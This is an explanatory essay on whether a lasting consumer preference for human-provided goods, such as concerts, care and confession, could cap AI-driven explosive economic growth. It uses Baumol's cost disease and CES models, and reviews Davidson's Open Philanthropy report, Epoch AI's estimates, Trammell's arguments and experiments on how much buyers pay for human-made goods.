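# Consumer preference for human-provided goods as a limit on AI-driven explosive growth

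## The objection and the economics behind it

Economists who study artificial intelligence disagree about how fast the world economy could grow once machines can do every job that people do. Some argue that growth would stay bounded even then, because buyers would still want certain things from other people, such as a live concert or a nurse's company. The supply of people grows slowly, so spending would concentrate on the few things that only people can provide, and ever cheaper machine-made goods would add less and less to economic growth. This demand might also hold up wages. The argument goes back to work that the American economist William Baumol began in the 1960s on the finances of theatres and orchestras.

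*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as growth of at least 30% a year in gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. That is about ten times today's rate. At 30% a year, GWP doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review from the research institute Epoch AI, adds that GWP must exceed 130% of its previous peak, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

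AI might produce explosive growth because it could make labor an accumulable input, which economists define as one whose stock people can raise by reinvesting output. Machines are already accumulable, but adding more brings diminishing returns when nobody is free to use them. Before about 1880, labor was accumulable too, because more output fed more people. More people had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth sped up. This feedback loop broke when birth rates fell as incomes rose. AI systems that could replace workers would restore it, because firms could spend their profits on more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth could pass 30% a year even without new inventions, if the equipment to do one person's work cost about $15,000 and the economy saved at least a fifth of its income.

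### Goods that only a person can supply

The economist Philip Trammell calls a good human-intrinsic when buyers value it partly because a person provides it, so a machine cannot supply the same thing. His example, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), is a concert, where hiring human performers is part of what it means to put one on, even once robots can play just as well. A rough test is whether buyers would still pay extra for a person if a machine gave the same result at the same price.

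A chess champion passes this test easily, because people still follow human chess even though computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. Davidson also names athletes, priests and carers as candidates. For many believers, confession depends entirely on the standing of the person who hears it, so the priest is nearly as clear a case. The carer is less clear, because a capable machine could do the lifting and washing and give medicine on time, but a patient may also want the company of someone who knows what it is to suffer.

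Baristas are a harder case still. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, the host grouped baristas with ballerinas as workers whom customers want to be human. The economist Alex Imas reports in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake and began hiring more staff per store. But the company's chief executive credited handwritten notes, ceramic cups and good seats together, so the value of human work is hard to isolate. Being human is mostly not an advantage for taxi drivers. Many passengers already prefer Waymo, a driverless service, to an Uber with a driver, and Forethought's essay predicts that nearly everyone eventually will.

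Many jobs could survive advanced AI without being human-intrinsic. A plumber may keep working because robots cannot yet reach under a sink, but that job ends when the robots improve. A notary may keep working because the law requires a human signature, but the client only wants the stamp, and a legislature can change the law.

The economist Daniel Susskind offers a way of sorting the work that would remain even if machines outperformed people at every economically useful task:

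- General-equilibrium limits come from comparative advantage. Machines may be better at everything and still be worth more in some uses than in others, so it pays to leave the remaining tasks to people. A great footballer who is also the world's fastest knitter should stick to football.
- Preference limits come from buyers who want a person. They may find beauty in human work, admire human achievement, or want someone who can feel what they feel.
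- Moral limits come from the belief that a person ought to perform the task, for instance when a court passes sentence.

Human-intrinsic goods fall under the preference limits. Comparative advantage leaves people with work to do, but it does not determine what that work pays. It also does not limit output, because more machines could do the same work. A moral limit works much like a preference when the buyer holds the moral view, and like any other legal restriction when voters impose it on everyone.

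### Baumol's argument

Baumol and his Princeton colleague William Bowen wanted to explain why performing arts organizations kept spending more than they earned. In a passage from their 1966 book, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they observe that a 45-minute Schubert quartet takes three hours of labor, 45 minutes for each of four players, and that nobody has found a way to do it with much less. Car makers have repeatedly reduced the labor needed to build a car. Musicians' pay still rises. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains that a quartet needs its players as much as a semiconductor company needs its assembly workers, and has to pay enough to keep them. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to cars.

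Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, extended this to the whole economy. He sorted activities by the role labor plays in them. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of labor it took to make, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. In teaching or live music, the labor is itself the product, and parents and audiences object when there is less of it. This is close to the idea of a human-intrinsic good, but his list of activities with slow productivity growth was broader. It included retailing, where he attributed the slow growth to the nature of the service and did not suggest that shoppers valued a human assistant.

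His model has two sectors. Output per hour never changes in the stagnant sector and grows at a constant rate r in the progressive one, while wages rise at rate r in both. The cost of a unit of progressive output therefore stays flat, and the cost of a unit of stagnant output climbs without limit. What follows depends on the buyers. If they keep the same division of spending between the two goods, stagnant output dwindles relative to the rest, and Baumol thought that fine hand-made pottery and large stately houses had already gone this way. If they insist on having the two goods in constant proportion, the stagnant sector absorbs nearly the whole workforce, and with a constant labor force total output grows at the rate

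r / (1 + Ke^(rt)),

where t is time and K is a constant that depends on the proportion. The denominator grows forever, so growth falls toward zero even though productivity in the progressive sector never slows.

Economists now call this pattern the Baumol effect: when productivity rises in some sectors but not in others, the lagging sectors' goods become relatively more expensive and can take a rising share of spending. In the simplest models, whether their share rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers or producers replace one good or input with another when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, buyers switch away from the more expensive good so readily that its share falls. If σ is exactly 1, shares stay constant. If σ is below 1, the goods are gross complements, so an abundance of one can't make up for a shortage of the other, and the scarce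 good's share rises. In the extreme case, σ = 0, the goods are consumed or used in constant proportions.

### From concerts to AI

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought this reasoning to AI. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat GDP as the joint result of a very large number of tasks, which they combine with a CES function, a standard formula that uses one constant elasticity of substitution throughout. Its parameter is ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. Suppose machines, with total capital K, perform a fraction β of the tasks, and people, with total labor L, perform the rest. Output is then

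Y = A[β^(1−ρ)K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where A stands for the general level of technology. Because ρ is negative, K^ρ shrinks toward zero as K grows. Pile up machines without end and the machine term disappears, leaving output that depends on technology and on human labor. The human tasks are the weak links in the chain.

In one simulation of the model, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the share left to people shrinks toward zero. Labor still earns around two-thirds of income in the long run, and growth settles at a steady rate. When σ is below 1, growth explodes only if machines take over every task.

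In the equation above, A multiplies human tasks along with machine ones, so better technology keeps raising output however scarce people are. A true ceiling requires some tasks that technology doesn't improve. Aghion and colleagues allow for this in a later version, where each task has its own productivity, and conclude that growth comes to depend on "what is essential but hard to improve". They point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth. They mostly had in mind tasks that are hard to improve for technical or physical reasons, such as the limits on a power plant's efficiency. Human-intrinsic goods, such as concerts and care, are hard to improve because buyers want a person to provide them.

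The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* uses the Baumol effect to argue against forecasts of AI-driven explosive growth. It cites work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed American productivity growth. Their finding is decent evidence that the effect is real, but it covers sectors that lagged for any reason, so it doesn't show how much of the economy buyers would choose to keep human.

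Preferences matter even when the obstacle is purely technical. Davidson illustrates this with a cheese sandwich, which takes three steps to make: baking the bread, making the cheese, and putting them together. If machines speed up the first two but not the third, sandwiches can be made no faster than somebody can assemble them. But the slow step would not matter if people were happy to eat bread and cheese separately.

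The same thing happened on a larger scale in farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, according to Imas. Machines made food plentiful, but people wanted only so much of it, so its price and its share of GDP fell. Davidson observes that if appetites had been endless, farming would have kept more of its share, and its rapid progress would have added more to overall growth.

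### The objection in four premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some goods are human-intrinsic.
2. Human-intrinsic goods are gross complements to everything else, so σ between the two groups is below 1.
3. The supply of human work is nearly fixed. Population grows slowly, and an hour of a person's attention remains an hour.
4. The preference lasts, however good the machines become and however rich the buyers.

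Chess shows that some human-intrinsic goods exist. The supply of human work is not quite fixed, because people who lose other jobs could move into caring or performing, but that shift can happen only once. The objection depends mostly on complementarity and on the preference lasting, and both are claims about taste in a world nobody has seen. People might come to prefer machines, as some taxi passengers have. The preference for human service might also strengthen as people get richer. Economists call a good a luxury when it takes a larger share of a person's budget as the budget grows, and human service may well be one. The basic CES function leaves this out, because its spending shares depend on prices but not on the size of the budget.

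People often draw two conclusions together from these premises, that growth is capped and that wages hold up, but the two are separable. The cap on growth requires σ below 1. Wages can hold up under a weaker condition, because people can earn more from an economy that keeps growing even if they receive a smaller share of its income. What happens to the labor share, the fraction of total income paid for human work, is a third question, on which Trammell and Imas disagree.

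### A worked example

Take an economy with two goods, one that machines make and one that only people can provide. Human-only goods start at 10% of the total, σ is 0.5 (so ρ is −1), and human output stays at 1. If M is machine output, the CES formula reduces to

Y = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1).

Now let machine output grow tenfold every five years, which is about 58% a year.

| Machine output | Total output | Share spent on human work | Average yearly growth over the preceding five years |
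|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | – |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% | under 2% |

However large M becomes, total output never passes 10, because the 0.1 in the denominator is fixed. Machine-made goods become so cheap that another tenfold increase in M barely raises total output, and nearly all spending goes to the people whose output has not changed. Their pay, measured in units of total output, rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 8.4 over the first two steps.

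In this simple setting, wages rise whatever the value of σ, but growth hits a ceiling only when the goods are gross complements. With σ equal to 1 and machine output at 100, total output is 63 and has no ceiling, human work keeps its 10% share, and pay is 6.3. With σ equal to 2, total output reaches 83 and the human share drops to about 1%, but pay is nine times its starting level. In a real labor market, people leaving automated jobs would increase the supply of human work and lower hourly pay.

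The ceiling in the example limits the level of output, but not how fast output can grow towards it. Over the first five years, output grows by about 50%, 46%, 41%, 34% and 28%. The first four of those rates count as explosive growth. If machine output grew tenfold in one year instead of five, total output would multiply by more than five in that year, and the ceiling would still be 10. Davidson makes the same point about an economy that eventually runs short of human carers.

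The preference limits how long the burst can last. An economy with room to grow tenfold can sustain growth of 30% a year for less than nine years, however capable its machines are. After that, the ceiling rises only as fast as the supply of human work, so if that supply grew by 1% a year, total output would eventually grow by about 1% a year too. A weaker initial preference for human-only goods, or a σ closer to 1, would make the ceiling much higher and the burst longer, which is why Epoch AI's researchers tried to estimate both.

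## Tom Davidson's reply in the 2021 report

Davidson asked whether economics gives good grounds for ruling out explosive growth before 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a roughly 80% chance of AI that speeds up growth about tenfold by then, and a strong economic case for steady 3% growth would have meant her forecast was far too high. He took several objections seriously but found no such case. Because his question was about output, his replies address whether growth is capped but leave open what people would earn.

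Davidson discusses the preference for human work under the heading "Automation limits", in one sentence of the main text and at slightly greater length in Appendix A. He calls automation limits "partially convincing". His only comment on the preference itself is that he doesn't expect it to be "the sole factor" preventing explosive growth. This doesn't rule out the preference preventing it in combination with something else, such as regulation or slow scientific experiments.

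Two of Davidson's general answers to limits on automation help little here. He suggests that people may have a finite set of abilities, which machines could eventually match, and that firms may reorganize their work to avoid a task machines can't do. Both answers address what machines can't do, but consumers may prefer a person even when a machine could do the task. A concert reorganized to do without performers, for example, is no longer what the audience paid for. Four other arguments address this preference more directly.

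### Buyers who don't mind machines

People differ in how much they want human service. Davidson argues that if one group didn't care, it could grow explosively and eventually drive up GWP. Suppose the group produces 1% of world output and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. Its output relative to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.3/1.03 each year, so the two are equal after ln 99 / ln(1.3/1.03) years, or about 20. World growth is then 16.5%, and it approaches 30% but never reaches it. If the group grew by 40% a year instead, world growth would pass 30% after about 18 years.

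The group would need to reinvest heavily and to own or be able to buy everything needed to make more machines, including ore, energy, land and chip factories. In a note, Davidson gives the limit on sustained growth as sA − δ, where s is the share of output reinvested, A is the yearly output from a unit of capital, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. To grow 30% a year, a group that reinvests half its output and loses a tenth of its capital each year needs 80 cents of yearly output from every dollar of capital. That requirement is not absurd, since Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions about cheap AI workers imply about $1.50.

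It is harder to see who would buy the group's output. In the objection's scenario, buyers elsewhere already have plenty of machine-made goods and want human company, which the group does not sell, so it would have to be its own main customer. Reinvestment uses half the output in the example, but the group's members must keep wanting more of what machines make with the other half. In his essay for Forethought, Trammell suggests that one person who might keep wanting more is a philanthropist who values creating happy artificial minds and never runs out of uses for capital.

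The 20-year figure also assumes that relative prices stay the same, but Baumol's argument gives a reason to expect them to change. If everyone outside the group sells human services, and these become 10% more expensive each year relative to the group's goods, catching up takes about 33 years. If the yearly increase were above 26%, the group would never catch up in value, however many machines it built.

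In a note, Davidson mentions a related possibility that the economist Anton Korinek raised in his review of the report. A virtual AI economy might grow at 30% a year while the human economy it interacts with grows more slowly. Whether GWP would then grow explosively depends on how much of the virtual economy's output statisticians count, and at what prices.

The argument from differing preferences weakens the objection, because an average preference for human service is not enough to cap growth if the people who accumulate the most capital don't share it. But the argument requires a group that has its own resources and keeps wanting more machine-made goods, not just a few people who don't mind robot carers.

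### Weapons, lawyers and other contests

In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the share of spending that goes to human tasks approaches 100%. Davidson doubts this would happen, because machines could also do the work that decides who holds power, such as controlling resources and developing military technology. For the human share to approach 100%, every actor would have to let the share of its spending on that work fall toward zero.

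As with food, a state could buy more drones every year with a shrinking share of its budget. But military power is relative, so neither of two equally rich neighbors could safely let its share fall alone. If one kept spending a tenth of its income on weapons while the other cut its share to 1%, the first would soon outgun the second.

In an essay for Forethought, Trammell analyzes this kind of spending as spending on "contest goods", whose value to a buyer depends on having more than rivals. His examples include military equipment, hacking, legal services and marketing. Suppose the benefit depends on c/C, the buyer's amount divided by everyone's total. One more unit raises that fraction by about 1/C, so if everyone doubles their holdings, an extra unit is worth half as much. The price halves while the quantity doubles, so the share of spending stays constant.

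He treats this as a natural middle case, but the share could also fall or rise. In a lawsuit, once both sides have spent enough, the evidence mostly decides the outcome and further spending achieves little, so the legal share eventually falls. In a war between small forces, luck sometimes lets the weaker side win. If forces become so large that the bigger spender almost always wins, an extra unit keeps its value however many there are, and the military share can rise indefinitely.

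This analysis reasonably supports Davidson's doubt that human work would absorb all spending, but it offers less support for explosive growth. When machine-made goods keep a constant share of spending, total output rises with their quantity raised to the power of that share. For total output to grow 30% a year, their quantity would have to grow 69% a year if their share were 50%, and 190-fold a year if it were 5%. Military spending is only a few percent of world output today, so contests would have to become a far larger part of the economy to produce explosive growth. Much of that growth would also do people little good, since GWP includes the weapons on both sides even when they cancel each other out.

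### If machines keep a constant share

How large would the constant share have to be? Spending shares stay constant when σ equals 1, and economists call the production formula for this case Cobb-Douglas. Davidson analyzes a version in Appendix C in which technology also improves:

Y = A^η K^α L_Y^γ W^(1−α−γ)

dA/dt = A^φ K^β L_A^λ W^(1−β−λ)

Y is output, A is technology, K is capital (including AI), and W is land. L_Y and L_A are the numbers of people working in production and in research. The exponents α and β measure capital's share in production and in research, and η measures how strongly technology raises output. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one, and is below 1 when ideas get harder to find.

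Hold the number of people and the amount of land fixed. Capital comes from reinvested output, so in steady growth the two grow at the same rate, g_K. If technology grows at rate g_A, the first equation gives g_K = ηg_A + αg_K, or g_K = ηg_A/(1−α). From the second equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(φ−1)K^β, which keeps rising if βg_K is greater than (1−φ)g_A. Substituting for g_K gives the condition for growth to accelerate without limit:

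ηβ/(1−α) > 1 − φ.

Davidson sets η to 1 and takes φ = −2 from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on American research, so the right-hand side is 3. If capital has the same share in production and research, that share must exceed 0.75, compared with about 0.4 today. He thinks it is unlikely to exceed 0.75 in the next couple of decades but possible by the end of the century.

Erdil and Besiroglu get a lower threshold of about 0.68, using the same evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Theirs is lower because they let research expand through investment alone, whereas at Davidson's threshold of 0.75, people and land still account for a quarter of the research. Davidson's condition also gives 0.68 if β is set to 1 and φ to −2.1, a slightly more precise value that he gives elsewhere.

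The lower figure seems better for testing the preference, because few patients care whether a person discovered their medicine. In this model, human-intrinsic goods and land could together make up nearly a third of spending without preventing accelerating growth.

The objection assumes σ is below 1, but Cobb-Douglas sets it at exactly 1. Davidson puts only limited weight on these thresholds because they don't carry over to the more general CES function. His appendix also covers a case much closer to the objection, in which σ between capital and labor is below 1 in production but above 1 in research. Output then eventually depends only on technology (A) and human labor, so with a fixed population it grows only as fast as A. Capital grows at that rate too, which makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A^φ. Technology growth accelerates only if φ is above zero, and the estimate is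 −2.1.

One of Davidson's answers to this case is that estimates of φ for computer hardware and machine-learning software are around 0.8, so progress in making AI systems could still speed up. He is most convinced by another answer, that fully automated research would find ways to automate production. That would address technical bottlenecks, but no discovery would remove a buyer's preference for a human provider. The case also overstates growth when buyers want human providers, because it assumes that better technology multiplies the output of human labor, and a string quartet gains little from better machines.

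However, new machines in these models are made from the same general output that includes concerts and care, which makes the models too pessimistic. As Trammell points out in the Forethought essay, machines could build more machines without any human-intrinsic input, so capital could keep multiplying even while people remained the bottleneck in consumption.

### Growth before the ceiling

Even if human work eventually takes most spending, growth can be explosive before then, as the worked example showed. Davidson concedes that a fixed set of human tasks rules out growth that accelerates forever. The peak growth rate depends on how quickly firms automate everything else and build up capital, how important the human tasks are, and how productive people are at those tasks at the start. Initial productivity matters because an economy that starts with plenty of care takes longer to run short of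 it.

Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the model with Aghion, considered 30% growth very unlikely when he reviewed the report. His *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* describes an Illinois farmer who set a record in 2018 by harvesting 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Such feats add little to GDP now that corn is so cheap, and Jones expects AI to run into many similar bottlenecks. Most of his examples are technical. For instance, adding more self-driving cars doesn't get anyone across town faster and may slow everyone down. But he also mentions restaurant meals and vacations, where some customers may be paying partly for human service.

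In a reply published with Jones's review, Davidson argues that output could rise enormously before Baumol effects become strong. Expert advice is scarce today, and people would use much more medicine, teaching and therapy if AI made them cheap. He also points out that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average GWP per person is about $10,000. Raising everyone to $1 million would multiply output by 100, and doing it in 18 years would require growth of about 30% a year.

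This reply works well against technical bottlenecks, because it doesn't depend on goods that have yet to be invented. It is weaker against a preference for people. Many clients may want a human therapist, and very rich households spend part of their money on other people's time, including that of nannies and private cooks. Even if everyone could have a rich person's medicines and cars, they could not all have a household staff. The tenfold ceiling in the worked example rules out a hundredfold increase.

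### Davidson's probabilities

In the main text, Davidson estimates a probability of more than one in three that AI able to replace human workers would lead to explosive growth, after allowing for all the objections. He estimates a probability of more than 30% that such AI arrives early enough for this to happen this century. Multiplying the two gives his headline estimate of a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century.

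That figure is a lower bound. Appendix G gives his central estimate for the same event, about 30%, and shows how he reached it:

- He gives 45% to the development by 2080 of a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any job a top human worker could do remotely.
- If that happens, he gives 80% to AI having a strong tendency to produce explosive growth.
- He gives 75% to no unanticipated bottleneck getting in the way.

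The product is 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without advanced AI brings it to about 28%, which he rounds up to 30%. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), a shorter summary for the funder's blog, puts the central estimate at around 25%. He warns that on a different day he might have said anything from 15% to 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe his 30% as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but the appendix puts that conditional probability at about 60%.

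None of these numbers isolates the preference for human work. The 80% applies to robots that substitute perfectly for human workers, which assumes there are no human-intrinsic goods. The preference fits most naturally within the remaining 25% chance of a bottleneck, and Davidson says he had done very little research on that question.

The appendix also defines explosive growth more strictly than the main text. It requires GWP per person to grow by more than 30% a year for over ten years. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply income per person by almost 14, so an economy where income per person could rise at most tenfold would not qualify, even if it grew far faster than 30% a year for several years.

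## Epoch AI's estimate of how strong the preference would have to be

Davidson did not separately estimate how much the preference for human work could limit growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu did two years later. They assumed that buyers would never accept machine versions of certain goods and that machines could make everything else in unlimited amounts, then calculated how far total output could rise.

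### The calculation

They describe consumers' tastes with a CES utility function,

U = (∫ c_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ),

where c_i is the amount of good i that people consume and the integral adds up all goods, numbered from 0 to 1. As before, ρ is negative because the goods are gross complements. Buyers want a fraction f of the goods only from people. If prices reflect what one more unit of each good is worth to buyers, GDP in this model grows at exactly the same rate as U, so a ceiling on one is a ceiling on the other.

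Start with one unit of every good and let machine output grow without limit. The machine-made terms shrink to zero, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues, leaving U = f^(1/ρ). Then let the people who used to make those goods move into human-only work. The whole workforce now serves a fraction f of the goods, so each of them gets 1/f times as much labor, and U rises by a further factor of 1/f. The total rise is

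f^(1/ρ) × 1/f = f^((1−ρ)/ρ).

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate this for nine combinations:

| Share f wanted only from people | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −2 (σ = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million-fold | 36,000-fold | 89-fold |
| 10% | 1 million-fold | 3,200-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 4,100-fold | 128-fold | 8-fold |

Epoch AI regards the values in the bottom right corner as pessimistic, and thinks f is more likely to be between 5% and 10% and σ about 0.7. With σ at 0.7, the formula gives a rise of about 2,150-fold if f is 10% and 21,700-fold if f is 5%. Even a 2,150-fold rise would allow 29 years of growth at 30% a year. Epoch AI concludes that the preference is "very unlikely" to block explosive growth, whereas it calls regulation "unlikely" to do so.

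They also point out that world output has grown enormously since the Industrial Revolution, much of it through automation. Anyone who had predicted then that a taste for human work would stop growth would have been wrong. This is a good reason not to assume that buyers will insist on human work, since most accepted machine-made cloth. But it is weak evidence about a ceiling on growth, because an economy can grow for a long time before reaching one.

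### How much depends on the assumptions

The 8-fold figure depends heavily on displaced workers moving into human-only work. If they don't, the formula is f^(1/ρ) and output only doubles. The earlier worked example had a tenfold ceiling because it also assumed that workers don't move. If everyone had been free to move, the ceiling would have been 100-fold.

Some of this movement is plausible. A former warehouse worker could become a good carer, though probably not a violinist people would pay to hear. If human-only goods employ 5% of workers today, the formula requires that work to absorb twenty times as many people with no loss of productivity. Still, even if nobody changes jobs, Erdil and Besiroglu's preferred values give a large rise, about 215-fold at f = 10% and nearly 1,100-fold at 5%.

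The formula can also be turned around to ask how large f would have to be to hold the total rise to eightfold:

| σ | If displaced workers move | If nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 54% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 13% |
| 0.33 | 25% | 2% |

Because every good starts with the same quantity and price, f is also a share of today's spending. At σ = 0.7, buyers would have to insist on human providers for roughly half of what they now buy. At σ = 0.33, if no workers move between jobs, 2% would be enough. Whether the preference limits explosive growth therefore depends at least as much on σ as on f.

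Erdil and Besiroglu offer 0.7 as a judgment about consumers. Elsewhere in the review they cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, but that range describes how easily American producers replace workers with capital. A hospital might readily replace clerks with software even though its patients would refuse to give up a nurse's company for any quantity of manufactured goods. Even if the range did apply to consumers, the total rise at f = 10% could be anywhere from 66-fold to 49 million-fold.

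Unlimited machine output is another generous assumption. If f is 10%, σ is 0.7 and workers move freely, but machines raise the output of every other good only a thousandfold, total output rises about 325-fold instead of 2,150-fold. That is still enough for 22 years of 30% annual growth, so this assumption matters much less than σ.

Timing matters more when the ceiling is low. An 8-fold rise must happen within about eight years to average 30% a year, and over 20 years it would average only 11%. But Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires only one year above 30%. In their pessimistic case, if firms automate an equal number of tasks each year for 15 years, until only the human-only quarter is left, growth starts at 8%, averages 15% and reaches 31% in the final year. Growth accelerates because each round of freed workers is spread over fewer remaining tasks.

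A larger f would make even this hard. At f = 50% and ρ = −2, output could rise less than threefold, and the whole rise would have to happen within four years for growth to average 30% a year. The formula holds f fixed, but if human service is a luxury, f could rise as people get richer, so 50% may be less extreme than it seems.

### Experiments on human-made goods

Erdil and Besiroglu don't derive their 5% to 10% from spending data. For the idea that people might prefer human therapists and teachers, they cite *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2021). The experiments in that paper were about tattoos, posters and eyeglasses. Granulo and colleagues expected people to care more about human work when a purchase expresses something about the buyer.

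In one experiment, 144 students imagined either getting a tattoo or having one removed, and read that a supervised robot would achieve identical results. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is the strongest preference for a person, the average was 5.03 for getting a tattoo and 4.03 for removing one. In another experiment, 322 people imagined being doctors choosing between two printed posters of a skull. Describing a poster as the work of a human designer rather than an algorithm raised its appeal by about 2.1 points out of 7 when it was for decoration, and by half as much when it was for teaching patients anatomy. An experiment with 402 people, which compared a painter with a drawing robot, gave similar gaps.

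The last experiment asked 201 people about new eyeglasses. They preferred human-made frames, averaging 4.47 on a six-point scale, but their average of 3.69 for lenses was statistically indistinguishable from indifference. The difference seemed to come from a desire for something unique, which participants associated with human work. If so, a machine that never made the same frame twice might satisfy some of these buyers, and their purchases would not belong in f.

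All of these choices were hypothetical. Imas and Graelin Mandel instead had people bid for physical art prints, varying how much AI had contributed and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but 21% to AI-made work. Imas attributes the difference to people feeling that anything made with AI is reproducible, however few copies exist. These percentages don't show how much more people would pay for a human-made print than for an AI-made one.

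A larger experiment with real payments found no preference for human work. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 1,025 people, some of whom designed simple computer games with the help of an AI coding agent. An AI working alone made other games from a single prompt, with no chance to test them. Buyers then said how much they would pay to play a game for at least a minute instead of a basic version, under rules that made it in their interest to answer honestly.

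In the first study, people paid an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human-designed ones. Games by 180 professionals in creative industries also sold for less than the AI's. To test whether buyers cared who designed a game, Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers who the designer was and left others to guess. Those who had to guess could not tell the AI's games from the human-designed ones. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Buyers had noticed who the designer was, since they later remembered correctly for 93% of games.

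Abel and Johnson (2025) found a similar result for fiction in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They gave 654 people a short story labeled as either human-written or AI-written. Readers rated the story lower when it was labeled AI-written, but the study found no difference in how long they spent reading it or how much they would pay to finish it. People may therefore express a preference for human work that has little effect on what they buy.

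These two experiments are good evidence that f should not include much casual entertainment. They are much weaker evidence about care, teaching or live performance, where the buyer meets the person providing the service. The human-designed games were also partly machine-made, since an AI wrote the code, and playing a stranger's game for a minute expresses very little about the player.

Even if every experiment found a price premium for human-made goods, the premium would not measure f. It shows what people will pay for the human version when the two versions cost about the same to make, whereas the objection concerns what they will buy once machine-made goods are much cheaper. In the case above where machines raise output a thousandfold, human-only goods become about 720 times as expensive relative to the rest. Someone who would pay 50% more for a human-made print today may well switch to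 machine-made prints long before that, in which case prints do not belong in f.

Premiums can also understate the preference for human providers. Hardly anyone pays a premium for a human nurse, because no hospital offers a machine that could replace one, yet patients might insist on human nurses at almost any price. Premiums also don't measure how much of a budget the preference affects. Measuring f would require knowing which goods and services people would keep buying from humans as the price gap widened, and what share of spending those purchases make up.

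### AI buyers and growth outside GWP

Two of Erdil and Besiroglu's other replies would hold even if f were large. One is that humans may not be the only buyers. If AI systems could own property and spend money, their purchases would count towards GWP, and they might not care whether a person had made what they bought.

This resembles Davidson's argument about a group of people who don't mind machines, except that AI buyers could multiply as fast as factories could build them. But statisticians currently count a data center's electricity as a business cost, not as consumption by the software running there. Governments would have to recognize AI systems as owners and consumers before their tastes could affect GWP in this way.

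The other reply is that energy use, chip production or military strength could explode even if GWP did not. In the worked example, machine output rose tenfold in the last five-year step while total output rose by about 8%. Anyone watching only GWP would have seen almost no sign of this, even though the number of factories or drones might have grown tenfold.

Erdil and Besiroglu are right that this matters for anyone who uses GWP to judge how disruptive AI will be. But their argument fails as a defense of explosive growth in GWP, because they accept that a preference for human-provided goods could prevent it.

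### Slow GDP growth after full automation

Trammell, who has since become an Epoch AI researcher, argues that the gap between GDP and technological progress could be even wider. He thinks measured growth could be slow even if machines did everything and nobody wanted human service. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. A good that becomes very abundant may lose nearly all its weight in that average.

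Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives an example with two goods and utility

U = ln(x₁) + x₂.

An extra unit of good 1 is worth 1/x₁, which falls as people have more of that good, while an extra unit of good 2 is always worth 1.

- At first only good 1 exists, and its quantity grows by 2% a year, so GDP does too.
- When x₁ reaches 1, full automation arrives and good 2 is invented. The two cost the same to make, and productivity in both grows by 30% a year for 14 years. People keep buying one unit of good 1 and put all the extra capacity into good 2, so GDP grows by 30% a year. By the end they have about 66 units of good 2.
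- After that, productivity in good 1 doubles every year, while productivity in good 2 stops growing. Good 1 has a 1/67 share of spending, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5% a year.

GDP growth ends up lower than before automation, even though machines make everything and one industry doubles its output every year. Without good 2, measured growth in the last stage would have been 100% a year, but people would have been worse off.

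In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell summarized the idea as "you can have Baumol after full automation". He thinks many goods go through a cycle. A new good is expensive and takes a small share of spending. Its share rises as it gets cheaper, then falls once people have plenty, as happened with food. If most spending is always on goods in the middle of this cycle, a steady supply of new goods could hold GDP growth down indefinitely. He thinks this is unlikely to keep growth as low as it is today for long.

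In a comment on the 2025 post, Jess Riedel replied that the example is still basically Baumol's argument. He argued that the slowdown comes from the shape of the utility function and would happen even if good 2 had always been available but people had not wanted it until they were rich enough. That version fits human-intrinsic luxuries well, since private tutoring, for example, is not new. Riedel still expects rapid GDP growth after advanced AI, provided that some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring other galaxies.

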